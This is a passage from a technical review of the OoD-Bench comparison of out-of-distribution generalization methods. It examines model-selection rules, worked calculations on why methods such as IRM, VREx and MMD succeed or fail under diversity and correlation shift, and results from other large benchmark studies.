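A more serious weakness is that Ye and colleagues did not choose the best of the 20 attempts in the same way on every dataset:

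| How the best attempt is chosen | Diversity group | Correlation group |
|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training environments | PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita | None |
| A validation environment unlike both training and test | Camelyon17 | NICO |
| Data from the test environment | None | Colored MNIST, CelebA |

They wanted to follow earlier work on each dataset, and they had a good reason to avoid the usual rule under correlation shift. On Colored MNIST, the training run with the best accuracy on held-out training data is probably the one that relies most on colour, so the usual rule would tend to discard the networks that had learned to ignore it. But the groups then differ in both the kind of shift and the amount of information about the test environment. A method could do better on the correlation group only because it benefits more from that information.

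IRM certainly profits. In DomainBed, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged over all three ways of holding out an environment of Colored MNIST, its accuracy depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Standard training | IRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Holding out a training environment | 34.2% | 36.3% | +2.1 |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | +11.7 |

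The same method can thus show either no advantage or a large one on the same dataset. *SAND-mask* (2021) lists a similar increase for IRM, from 52.0% to 67.7%, though these figures probably come from the later edition of DomainBed.

Selecting models by their test performance helps most when a method has a setting that strongly affects the result. In the search ranges from the earlier version of OoD-Bench, the penalty weight of IRM and VREx ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of training steps before the penalty takes full effect ranges from 1 to 10,000. On Colored MNIST, twenty draws from these ranges will include some networks that follow colour and some that resist it, and the test data can be used to pick the best one. Standard training varies only its learning rate and batch size there, so its networks differ much less and selection has less effect.

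IRM's result on Colored MNIST still shows that IRM can find a rule that standard training misses, given the right penalty weight, but not that a user without test data would find that weight.

Camelyon17 and NICO are the only two datasets from different groups that share a selection rule, so they are the fairest pair to compare. RSC scores above the error bar of standard training on both, with 94.9% against 94.7% on Camelyon17 and 74.3% against 72.1% on NICO. VREx and GroupDRO gain no points on NICO, while GroupDRO gains one on Camelyon17. MMD, SagNet and DANN fit the expected pattern, gaining under diversity shift and losing under correlation shift. The division between the winners under each kind of shift is therefore much less clear when the selection rule stays the same. However, one pair of datasets is not conclusive, and RSC's lead on NICO is smaller than the combined uncertainty of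 the two results.

### The test on ImageNet-V2

On ImageNet-V2, CORAL and two other methods performed worse than standard training. This reversed the ranking from the diversity-shift benchmarks, as Ye and colleagues had predicted from the shift estimates.

The test checks a prediction made in advance, which is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, and it uses natural photographs at a realistic scale. But CORAL's deficit is small, and the test is one-sided because it leaves out methods that should gain from correlation shift, such as IRM and VREx. A convincing version would include them. This is difficult with ImageNet because these methods need at least two environments and ImageNet comes as only one.

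The premise that ImageNet-V2 has substantial correlation shift is also uncertain. Its estimated correlation shift was 0.13 in the earlier version of the paper and 0.49 in the final one, and Ye and colleagues now give 0.24 with their reworked code. All three values exceed the estimated diversity shift of 0.01, so the expected direction stays the same. But the small number of images per class suggests that much of the estimate could be sampling error. If so, there may be little correlation shift for the methods to fail on.

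### Changes between versions of the benchmark

With the reworked code, Ye and colleagues estimate that Office-Home, one of the four datasets in the diversity group, has a diversity shift of 0.07 and a correlation shift of 0.07, so neither dominates. Dropping it would change several totals but not the list of winners, because RSC, MMD and SagNet would keep positive diversity scores and VREx and GroupDRO would stay at −1 (own arithmetic).

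The change to CelebA matters more. The earlier version lists 1,386 blond men in the two training environments and another 1,387 in the test environment, for a total of 2,773. The final version uses 1,748, which is practically every blond man in CelebA. Unless the earlier counts are misprints, about a thousand photographs must have appeared in both training and test (own arithmetic). Blond men are the rarest blond group in training, so a network that relies on gender would fail on them. A network that had memorised their photographs could have classified them correctly in the test without learning to use hair colour.

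The final split has only 362 blond men in the test environment and no longer needs any overlap. This is an improvement, but the CelebA scores in the two versions now measure different things. A method keeping its rank across versions would therefore be weak evidence of stability, and a change in rank could be due to the repaired test set.

NICO has the same split in both versions, so it is a better check on the shift estimates. Its estimated correlation shift fell from 0.53 to 0.24, and the reworked code gives 0.20. NICO stays in the correlation group each time, so the grouping is more reliable than the estimated values.

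### Reporting a comparison of methods

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The most useful fix is to report the difference in accuracy from standard training on each dataset, with its uncertainty, instead of a score of +1, 0 or −1. For IRM, the differences are +30.3 ± 2.6 on Colored MNIST, −1.8 ± 1.3 on CelebA and +1.2 ± 2.6 on NICO (calculated here, treating the runs as independent). The ranking score reduces these to +1, −1 and 0, so the gain on Colored MNIST and the uncertain loss on CelebA cancel out.

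The uncertainty shrinks if the runs come in pairs. In each repeat $r$, the method and standard training should use the same data split, the same random seed where possible and the same number of attempts. Subtracting the two accuracies within each repeat gives a difference $d_r$, and $R$ repeats give

$$\bar d=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}d_r,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt R},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If a split happens to be difficult, it lowers both accuracies and largely drops out of the difference. Without pairing, three repeats are far too few for a dataset like NICO. The error bar of 1.6 points for standard training implies that single results vary by about 2.8 points, so it would take about 16 repeats of each method to bring the standard error of the difference down to one point (own arithmetic).

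Model selection needs the same care, since Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard the selection rule as part of any proposed method. A comparison between shifts should apply one rule to every dataset, or report every dataset under each of several rules. Selecting models on held-out training data is realistic but puts robust methods at a disadvantage when a spurious feature is present. A separate validation environment is a reasonable compromise. NICO has one in which the background doesn't predict the label, and a version of Colored MNIST with randomly assigned colours would serve the same purpose. Any report of the results should state that such data was available, because users without it can't expect the same accuracy.

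Results for the two shifts belong in separate tables, with every dataset shown. An overall average would give IRM a large lead that comes almost entirely from Colored MNIST. Each table should also include the accuracy of guessing and, where it can be calculated, the best accuracy that core features allow. For Colored MNIST these are 50% and 75%, so GroupDRO's 32.5%, which is counted as a win, is worse than guessing.

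## Explaining why a method helps against one shift

Many of the specialised methods keep the average training error and add a penalty to it:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R^e(f)+\lambda\,\Omega(f).$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the error in training environment $e$, $\Omega$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty steers a network away from a feature only if using that feature increases $\Omega$. Each family of methods depends on a different property of the training data, so a method can be useless on a dataset because the data lacks that property.

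| Family | What it adds to standard training | What the training data has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Feature alignment (CORAL, MMD, DANN) | A penalty when internal features have different distributions in different environments | Unwanted features that are commoner in some environments than in others |
| Invariant prediction (IRM, VREx) | A penalty when the best final classifier, or the error, differs between environments | Unwanted features that predict the label better in some environments than in others |
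| Worst-group weighting (GroupDRO) | More weight on the group with the largest error | A group where the unwanted features do badly |
| Feature suppression (RSC) | Training steps with the most influential features hidden | Other features that also predict the label |
| Style randomization (SagNet) | Training steps with the styles of different images mixed | Unwanted features that belong to image style |

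Researchers have directly tested only some of these explanations. Many of the others rest on calculations with simplified data. These calculations fit the published accuracies but don't prove that real networks behave the same way. The worked examples below are this report's own arithmetic unless a source is named.

### Feature alignment and the missing label

CORAL and MMD directly measure the difference between the environments' internal features. DANN trains a second network to guess the environment from the features, and trains the feature extractor to make those guesses fail. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) groups the three methods together because they all constrain the features to be statistically independent of the environment.

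None of the three penalties uses the label. On Colored MNIST this is fatal, because the two training environments look almost the same without it:

| Share of digits | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 50% | 50% |
| 5 or higher | 50% | 50% |
| Colour matches shape | 70% | 65% |
| Colour matches label | 90% | 80% |

Features that record only colour have the same distribution in both environments, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight. It therefore does not make the network rely less on colour than it would under standard training. The penalty is also zero for features that record only shape. It is positive only for features that record both, because of the small difference between 70% and 65%. If anything, this pushes the network to use colour or shape alone, and colour gives the lower training error.

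Ignoring the label probably also explains why the MMD distance between training and test images barely changed when Ye and colleagues reversed the colours.

One fix is to align features separately within each label. Among digits with label 1, 90% are red in one environment and 80% in the other, so this alignment penalizes colour but not shape. However, conditional MMD, which aligns features this way, scored only 29.4% on the colour task of Kaur and colleagues, no better than ordinary MMD at 29.7%. Penalizing colour is evidently not enough if the penalty is too weak to offset colour's advantage in training accuracy.

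Alignment makes more sense under diversity shift. If brush strokes appear only in paintings and flat colour only in cartoons, the penalty discourages features that encode either. The outlines that remain may also work on sketches. This assumes that the training domains differ from one another in the same ways that they differ from the test domain.

Alignment also assumes that the core features are equally common everywhere. If deer make up 80% of the pictures from one camera and 20% from another, a feature that identifies deer perfectly has a different distribution at each camera, and alignment penalises it. This might explain why MMD and CORAL both lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita in OoD-Bench. But unequal species counts can't be the whole explanation, because CORAL did slightly better than standard training on the same dataset with a larger network (47.6 ± 1.0% against 46.1 ± 1.8%). *Diverse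 Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) lists these DomainBed results for comparison.

### Why MMD still scored 50.7% on Colored MNIST

CORAL scored about the same as standard training on Colored MNIST in OoD-Bench, as expected if alignment can't separate colour from shape. MMD is also an alignment method but scored 50.7 ± 0.1%, so its result needs another explanation.

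The most likely explanation is that the network gave the same answer for almost every image, which would also account for the tiny error bar. Digits 0 to 4, which are labelled "0", make up about 51% of MNIST, so after the random label flips, always answering "0" is right about 50.5% of the time. Selecting models on the test environment picks a network that always gives the same answer over one that follows colour and scores 10% or 30%.

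The penalty could produce such a network through sampling noise. In theory colour alone incurs no penalty, but training estimates the penalty from small batches. With 64 images per environment, the share of red digits typically differs between environments by about nine percentage points by chance. Only features that are the same for every image bring the penalty to zero in every batch, so a large enough penalty weight can push the network towards ignoring its input.

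This explanation is untested. Training accuracy would settle it, because a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% in training, while one that uses shape scores 75% and one that uses colour scores 85%. IRM scored a similar 50.0 ± 0.1% on the colour task of Kaur and colleagues, so collapse may not be limited to MMD.

### How VREx and IRM use unequal reliability

VREx penalises the variance of the errors across training environments. With the plain error rate as the measure of error, Colored MNIST gives:

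| Rule | Error in environment 1 | Error in environment 2 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Shape has the lower total only if

$$0.25<0.15+0.0025\,\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda>40 .$$

With a weight of 10, for example, the colour rule's total is 0.175 and VREx still selects it. The weight has to be large because the penalty squares an already small difference.

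Real networks minimise cross-entropy, a loss that also depends on how confident each prediction is, and they can combine both features. The gradient of the VREx objective shows what happens then:

$$\nabla\big(\bar R+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Big[1+2\lambda\big(R^e-\bar R\big)\Big]\nabla R^e ,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean error. VREx therefore behaves like standard training with a multiplier on each environment. The multiplier rises above 1 where the error is above average, and falls below 1, possibly below zero, where the error is below average.

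If the multipliers reach 3 for the environment with 20% colour disagreement and −1 for the one with 10%, the network trains as if colour disagreed with the label in (3 × 20% − 10%) / 2 = 25% of cases. Neither environment has that rate, and this is the extrapolation in the method's full name, variance risk extrapolation. At 25%, colour is no more reliable than shape, and any heavier penalty makes the predictions follow shape when the two disagree. With cross-entropy, an ideal network reaches the 25% rate at a penalty weight of about 24.

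Both thresholds are well inside the range of weights that Ye and colleagues searched, so the calculation is consistent with VREx's success on Colored MNIST. Plotting accuracy against the penalty weight would test directly for the switch.

IRM uses the same difference in another way. It splits the network into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a final classifier $w$. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the version used in practice as

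$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi,w)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_w R^e(\Phi,w)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is zero when no small change to the classifier would reduce the error in environment $e$. For a colour feature, the best classifier gives odds of 9 to 1 that colour matches the label in one environment and 4 to 1 in the other. No single classifier is best in both environments, so the penalty stays positive. For shape, the odds are 3 to 1 in both, so the same classifier is best in each and brings the penalty to zero.

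### When the training environments agree

Now suppose the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons, the test domain is sketches, and a texture feature predicts the label with 10% error in each training domain. Sketches lack that texture. Because the training errors are equal, every multiplier in the VREx gradient is 1 for a texture-based rule, so the penalty does not push training away from that rule at any weight. The best classifier for texture is also the same in every training domain, so IRM's penalty is zero too. The feature fails only on sketches, which neither method uses in training.

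*Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related case, "spurious invariant features", which have the same distribution in all the training domains but not beyond them. By that definition, label-blind alignment can't remove them either.

A penalty on unequal errors can do harm under diversity shift, because some domains are harder than others. Suppose a network that uses only core features makes 5% errors on photos and 20% on cartoons. Its VREx multiplier for photos is 1 − 0.15λ, which becomes negative when λ exceeds about 6.7. Training then pushes up the error on photos. Tuning λ to a small value can avoid this, but VREx then behaves much like standard training.

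These examples explain why VREx might not help under diversity shift. They are consistent with its drops in performance on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, but not with its small gain on PACS. No experiment has isolated either effect on those datasets.

### Why GroupDRO barely helped on Colored MNIST

GroupDRO minimises the largest group error, which is $\max_e R^e(f)$ when the groups are the training environments. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule's largest training error is 20% and the shape rule's is 25%, so GroupDRO selects the colour rule over the shape rule.

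GroupDRO can shift all its weight to the harder environment, but unlike VREx, it never gives an environment negative weight. It therefore trains as if colour disagreed with the label between 10% and 20% of the time, and can't reach the 25% at which shape predicts the label as well as colour does. This fits its small gain over standard training.

Defining the groups differently would reverse the conclusion. If each combination of label and colour is a group, the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the four groups, while the shape rule is wrong on a quarter of the images in each group. GroupDRO would then strongly favour the shape rule. But this grouping requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature and recording it for every training image, so the result would be little evidence about the version of GroupDRO that receives only environment labels.

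Under diversity shift, giving extra weight to the hardest training domain helps if the test domain resembles it. The method cannot identify a feature that works in every training domain but is missing from the test domain.

### Hiding strong features and mixing styles

RSC and SagNet do not need separate training environments. RSC finds the internal features that most influence a prediction, sets them to zero during part of training, and makes the network predict from the rest. SagNet mixes style statistics, such as the mean and spread of internal features, between images and discourages predictions based on style alone.

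RSC probably helps by making the network learn redundant features. A network that has learned both texture and outline can still use the outline when the texture is unfamiliar. This would explain RSC's gains on PACS and Terra Incognita, although part of the apparent gain could be chance.

Redundancy is much less useful on Colored MNIST. RSC hides colour only during training, so the network can still use it at test time. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so even a network that has learned shape perfectly should predict from colour when the two disagree. Photographs have more reliable labels, so their core features can in principle outweigh a misleading background. That would fit RSC's good result on NICO and its poor one on Colored MNIST, but RSC also did worse than standard training on CelebA, which consists of photographs.

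SagNet's results are easier to explain on PACS, where the shift is a change of style, than on the correlation benchmarks. SagNet mixes colour and texture statistics, which won't remove a snowy background or a person's gender because these are part of the image's content. Colour in Colored MNIST is style, so SagNet should have helped there, but it scored about the same as standard training. One possible reason is that the two-layer perceptron used in that test represents features as a plain list of numbers, without the image-like maps from which SagNet normally computes style. Running SagNet on Colored MNIST with a convolutional network would test this.

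### Bias, variance and weight averaging

Ramé and colleagues give a more formal explanation for a method outside the OoD-Bench comparison. They fine-tune several networks from the same pretrained starting point and average their weights into one network. If the networks are close enough, the averaged network's predictions nearly match the average of their separate predictions.

For squared error, the expected error of an average of $M$ networks on the test domain is

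$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+\text{locality}.$$

Bias is the difference between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much individual runs' predictions vary around that average. Covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction. The locality term grows as the networks' weights move further apart.

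The formula follows from how averages behave. Averaging $M$ predictions doesn't change their expected value, so the bias stays the same. The variance of the average is the sum of $M$ variance terms and $M(M-1)$ covariance terms, divided by $M^2$. If the runs are unrelated, the covariance is zero and averaging divides the variance by $M$. If they all make the same prediction, the covariance equals the variance and averaging has no effect.

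To illustrate correlation shift, suppose a red digit has label 0, but every network has learned that red means 1 and gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. The squared error is 0.81, all of it bias, and an average of 20 networks still predicts 0.9. For diversity shift, suppose a blue digit has label 0. No training digit was blue, so half the networks predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. Their expected squared error is 0.41, of which 0.25 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. Averaging 20 unrelated networks reduces the expected error to about 0.26.

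Ramé and colleagues make the link general. They show that bias on the test domain contains the term

$$\int_{\mathcal{X}_T\cap\mathcal{X}_S}\big(f_T(x)-f_S(x)\big)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx ,$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the labelling rules of the training and test domains, $\mathcal{X}_S$ and $\mathcal{X}_T$ are the inputs that occur in each, and $p_T$ is the test distribution. They identify this term with correlation shift. For very wide networks, and training images that are all dissimilar, they also show that variance grows with the MMD distance between training and test inputs. Roughly speaking, the training data constrains predictions less on images far from anything in it.

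OoD-Bench's diversity and correlation shifts correspond only loosely to variance and bias. The formula for bias has another term for inputs that never occur in training, so diversity shift can increase bias as well as variance, as in the blue digit example. The correlation term compares labels given the *full image*, so it measures concept shift and is zero for NICO, however misleading the background is.

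The proof also assumes that the average network is almost correct on every input that can occur in training. This excludes the usual failure on NICO, where some training pictures show animals on snow, but too few to stop the network from relying on the background. The theory assumes noise-free labels, which Colored MNIST doesn't have. Its central point still holds despite these limits, because averaging can't correct an error that every network makes.

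### Testing the bias-variance account

On the five natural-image datasets in DomainBed, averaging 60 networks with a pretrained final classifier gave an average accuracy of 68.0%, compared with 65.6% for standard training from the same starting point. Ramé and colleagues used training-domain data to choose models, so the gain doesn't depend on access to test data.

They also tested the mechanism on Office-Home, where averaging raised accuracy more when the networks made errors on different images, as the covariance term predicts. A rival explanation is that averaging works by finding a flat solution, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method that seeks flat solutions directly, found solutions that were at least as flat or nearly so, but it raised accuracy on the "Art" domain only from 62.9% to 63.5%, while averaging 20 networks raised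 it to 67.3%. This is good evidence that flatness alone doesn't explain the gain.

Office-Home is a slightly awkward choice for a theory about diversity shift, since the reworked estimates of Ye and colleagues put its two shifts at the same low value. The stronger test of the contrast is Colored MNIST, where the theory predicts no benefit. On the split with reversed colours, the accuracies were:

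| Method | Chosen on training-domain data | Chosen on test-domain data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Average of 20 networks' weights | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Average of 20 networks' predictions | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% |

As predicted, averaging leaves accuracy under ordinary selection near 10%, the accuracy of a rule that uses only colour. The comparison in the right-hand column is unfair and makes averaging look harmful, because standard training is scored on its best attempt on the test domain, while a uniform average includes every attempt.

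Averaging weights also lost 2.4 points when the test environment had 90% colour agreement, while averaging predictions lost only 0.5. In this split, the mixed training data makes colour nearly useless. The extra loss probably comes from networks whose weights were too far apart to average well, not from correlation shift.

This explanation has passed a direct test, but only on one artificial dataset, where all the networks learn the same wrong rule. With photographs, some runs might rely on the background and others on the object. Their errors would then include variance, so averaging might help even under correlation shift. The explanation also covers only averaging, not the gains of RSC or MMD on particular datasets.

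### When invariant prediction fails

IRM and VREx had no convincing lead on CelebA or NICO, although the Colored MNIST calculations suggest that they should help against correlation shift. The analysis by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggests why. In their model, every environment has the same core features, but the label's link to $d_e$ other features varies in strength. They assume unlimited data, so the failures they find come from the objective itself.

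When the image is a linear function of these features and the method learns a linear extractor, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise, it can combine several unstable features into one that looks stable. This result was checked in a small experiment on synthetic data.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose colour and background both predict the label, with the following strengths (the distance of the class average from zero, with equal noise in both features):

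| Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Background | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Colour + background | 4 | 4 | −4 |

Each feature alone is unstable, and IRM would penalise it. Their sum is equally reliable in both training environments, so the best classifier for it doesn't change, and the IRM and VREx penalties are both zero. In the test environment both links reverse, and a predictor that uses the sum fails. A third training environment with strengths of, say, 1 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable.

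Colored MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, so it loosely satisfies the condition. The NICO split also has two training environments, but its photographs probably contain far more than one unstable feature. This could plausibly explain the difference in results, but confirming it would require an experiment with more environments and the same total amount of data.

The result is worse for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses core features near the training data and every available feature elsewhere. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all training examples, so its penalty is tiny when there are many unstable features. In a test environment far enough from training, it behaves like a model from standard training on nearly every input. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong almost everywhere.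 Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the results extend to methods closely related to IRM.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but not that training will find it, and IRM did beat standard training on Colored MNIST. Still, a near-zero penalty on the training environments doesn't guarantee that a network will ignore spurious features in a very different environment.

### Why no fixed constraint suits every shift

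Kaur and colleagues argue that no method based on one fixed independence condition can work well on every kind of shift. They start from how a spurious attribute came to be related to the label. The table shows whether the core features satisfy two common independence conditions in each case. The scanner and NICO examples are not from their paper.

| Relation between attribute and label | Example | Features independent of the attribute | Features independent of the attribute within each label |
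|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rotation of a digit | Correct | Correct |
| The label causes the attribute | Colour in Colored MNIST | Wrong | Correct |
| Both have a common cause | Age affects both disease and choice of scanner | Correct | Wrong |
| Selection links them | Backgrounds in the NICO split | Wrong | Correct |

Colored MNIST shows why requiring unconditional independence can be wrong. In the first training environment, shape matches colour in 70% of the images because both are related to the label. A method that requires features to be independent of colour would therefore have to discard some information about shape. Within each label, shape and colour are unrelated, so a method that requires independence only within each label doesn't have to discard that information.

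The advice reverses when the label and the scanner type share a common cause. Suppose older patients are more likely to have a disease and more likely to be scanned on a portable machine. Among patients with the disease, those whose scans show only weak signs of it are more often old, and so more often scanned on that machine. Disease signs and scanner type are then related within the label, although they are unrelated overall, so forcing independence within each label would distort the core feature.

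Kaur and colleagues prove that a predictor must satisfy the same conditions as the core features, or its error will be higher in some environment than in others. This explains how a well-tuned method can succeed on one dataset and fail on another. Their experiments compare correct and incorrect conditions directly. The proof does not predict how large a failure will be on a given benchmark.

A method can also impose a correct condition and still fail. Label-blind alignment requires features to be independent of the environment, which is correct for the digit's shape in Colored MNIST. The method fails there because colour is also independent of the environment, so the condition doesn't exclude it.

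Choosing the right condition therefore requires knowing how the data arose. Kaur and colleagues show that one can sometimes infer the type of relation from the data if all the relevant attributes are recorded. But if the core features are also correlated with the environment, for instance because one hospital sees more women, the data aren't enough to distinguish a causal link from a common cause or from selection, so someone has to supply that information.

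## Checking the pattern against other large comparisons

OoD-Bench tested the two kinds of shift on different datasets. When a method does well on tissue images and badly on coloured digits, the reason could be the kind of shift or any other difference between the datasets. Comparisons by other research groups help to distinguish between these explanations.

A comparison can count against the claim in two ways. Methods that help under one kind of shift might also help under the other. Or methods might be just as inconsistent between two datasets with the *same* kind of shift, in which case sorting shifts into kinds doesn't predict which methods will work. Let $\bar r_{\text{within}}$ be the average correlation of methods' scores between datasets with the same kind of shift, and $\bar r_{\text{between}}$ the average between datasets with different kinds. The two-kind account needs

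$$\bar r_{\text{within}}>\bar r_{\text{between}} .$$

A low $\bar r_{\text{between}}$ proves little unless it is compared with the correlations within each group. The two groups in OoD-Bench have a correlation of about −0.11, which we would also expect if no benchmark predicted any other.

### Creating different shifts in one dataset

Olivia Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind kept the dataset fixed and changed the shift. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, they took images with known attributes, made one attribute the label and another the irrelevant one, and chose which combinations appeared in training. The test set always contained every combination equally often. One of their datasets, dSprites, shows ellipses, hearts and squares in different colours. If shape is the label, the three training sets look like this:

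| Name in the study | Training images | Closest term in OoD-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Each shape almost always has its own colour | Correlation shift |
| Low-data drift | One colour is rare | None (a frequency shift) |
| Unseen data shift | One colour is missing | Diversity shift |

With three colours, a training set in which colour perfectly matches shape gives a correlation shift of 0.67 under the original formulas, and one that leaves out a colour gives a diversity shift of 0.17 (own arithmetic). Each set produces only one kind of shift, which is hard to achieve with photographs collected for other purposes.

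Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on six image datasets, training more than 85,000 models. Four datasets were synthetic, and the other two, Camelyon17 and iWildCam (wildlife camera photos), were real. The methods included IRM, CORAL, DANN and SagNet, and simpler choices that OoD-Bench didn't count as methods, such as the network architecture, augmentation (randomly altering the training images) and pretraining on ImageNet.

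The best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different value of the irrelevant attribute, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining did best under low-data drift, and pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations ranked highest under unseen data shift.

But these three approaches also did well outside their best setting. Pretraining and ImageNet augmentation improved on the ordinary network under spurious correlation too, and CycleGAN ranked well under unseen data shift. A method can therefore still work under a shift where another method does better. The specialised domain generalization methods fared worse, with limited gains that came mostly under low-data drift and unseen data shift, and they were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

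The results also varied a lot within a single kind of shift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the synthetic datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and a vision transformer or a plain multilayer perceptron on iWildCam. In dSprites, every method was almost perfect at naming the colour of an unseen shape, but many did poorly at naming the shape in an unseen colour. The dataset and the kind of shift were the same in both tasks, so neither explains the difference. Colour is probably easier for a network to learn than shape.

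### Why augmentation can work on both kinds

A researcher who already knows that colour is irrelevant can deal with both shifts by randomly recolouring the training images. Recolouring breaks any tie between colour and shape, and it supplies missing colours such as blue.

IRM and VREx don't have that knowledge and depend on differences between the training environments. This suggests that a method's success carries over more easily when it uses information from outside the training data than when it has to find that information in the data. The results for CycleGAN fit this suggestion. CycleGAN learns from recorded attribute values, so it can't reliably redraw an image in a colour absent from the training data, and its gains were largest under spurious correlation.

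Outside knowledge can also be wrong for a given dataset. Random colour changes were essential on two of the synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where the colour of stained tissue may carry information about the cells. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites but hurt on iWildCam.

This also makes the results easier to reconcile with OoD-Bench. Its standard training already largely included pretraining and augmentation, which worked under several shifts, so the benchmark mostly compared training penalties and similar techniques. Wiles and colleagues also found those disappointing.

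### The main evidence against the pattern

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, used the same three kinds of shift and directly contradicted OoD-Bench. They found that a model that improved under one shift tended to do well under the others, even if it was designed for one specific shift. Simple augmentations did best overall.

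The study covered 26 algorithms, eight datasets and more than 100,000 models. For each of five datasets with recorded attributes, the researchers created 33 training sets, nine with a single shift and 24 with combinations of shifts. Three further datasets had natural shifts, bringing the total to 168 pairs of training and test data. On the five controlled datasets, they tuned every method on spare data from the training distribution. This is a more direct test of whether success carries over than OoD-Bench, which changed both the dataset and the selection rule between its two groups.

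This comparison is a less direct test of the methods that OoD-Bench compared. Only two of the 26 algorithms, IRM and a related method called CausIRL, try to find features that stay reliable across environments. The others include five network architectures, four kinds of augmentation and six large pretrained models. If some of these are better at recognising images in general, they will tend to do better under every shift. Results on different shifts can then rise and fall together even if a particular penalty helps with only one shift.

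In the spurious-correlation setting, the training data also contains little that such penalties can use. In Jeon and colleagues' example, the training data has only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, so nothing in the images shows whether the task is to name shapes or colours. In Colored MNIST, some images break the link between colour and label, and the number of these exceptions differs between the two training environments. Without exceptions, a method can succeed only through outside knowledge or a built-in preference for shape, which favours augmentation and pretraining. The study is good evidence that some ways of improving a model work under several shifts, but it doesn't show that IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST would carry over to PACS.

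### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found a division between kinds of shift that looks more like the one in OoD-Bench. They studied subpopulation shift, where the test data contains the same sorts of examples as training but in different proportions, and extended the term to groups missing from training. They describe each dataset as a mixture of four basic shifts:

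- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with a label in training but not in the test. This is close to correlation shift.
- Attribute imbalance: an attribute value is rare in training, without being tied to a label. This is a frequency shift.
- Class imbalance: some labels are rare in training. OoD-Bench excludes this case by assuming that label frequencies don't change.
- Attribute generalization: an attribute value is missing from training. This is close to diversity shift.

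They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, medical notes and chest X-rays, training over 10,000 models. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. In the main comparison the algorithms had no attribute labels at all, so they chose settings by accuracy on the worst *class*. On six of the datasets, this rule lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points compared with choosing by the true worst-group accuracy, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points.

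Yang and colleagues concluded that existing algorithms bring consistent gains under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little under attribute imbalance and none under attribute generalization. To find out why, they balanced the training data for one part of the network at a time, either the feature extractor or the final classifier. The changes in worst-group accuracy, in points relative to standard training, were:

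| Shift | Feature extractor balanced | Final classifier balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This seems to be because standard training already learns useful core features under spurious correlation but gives them too little weight. Retraining the classifier on balanced data corrects the weights, but it can't help much if the feature extractor fails to recognise an object in an unfamiliar setting.

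However, part of the gain under spurious correlation may come from class imbalance instead. Most of the datasets with a spurious correlation also have a rare class, and a method without attribute labels can only balance classes. The published accuracies allow a rough check, because some datasets have only one of the four shifts. The table covers 15 specialised methods. It omits a sixteenth, LISA, which reduces to Mixup without attribute labels and so has identical results. The counts and medians were calculated for this report.

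| Dataset | Shifts present | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Methods that did better | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 10 of 15 | +0.5 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 11 of 15 | +9.3 |
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 15 of 15 | +5.0 |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 12 of 15 | +32.0 |
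| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 80.4% | 12 of 15 | +3.0 |
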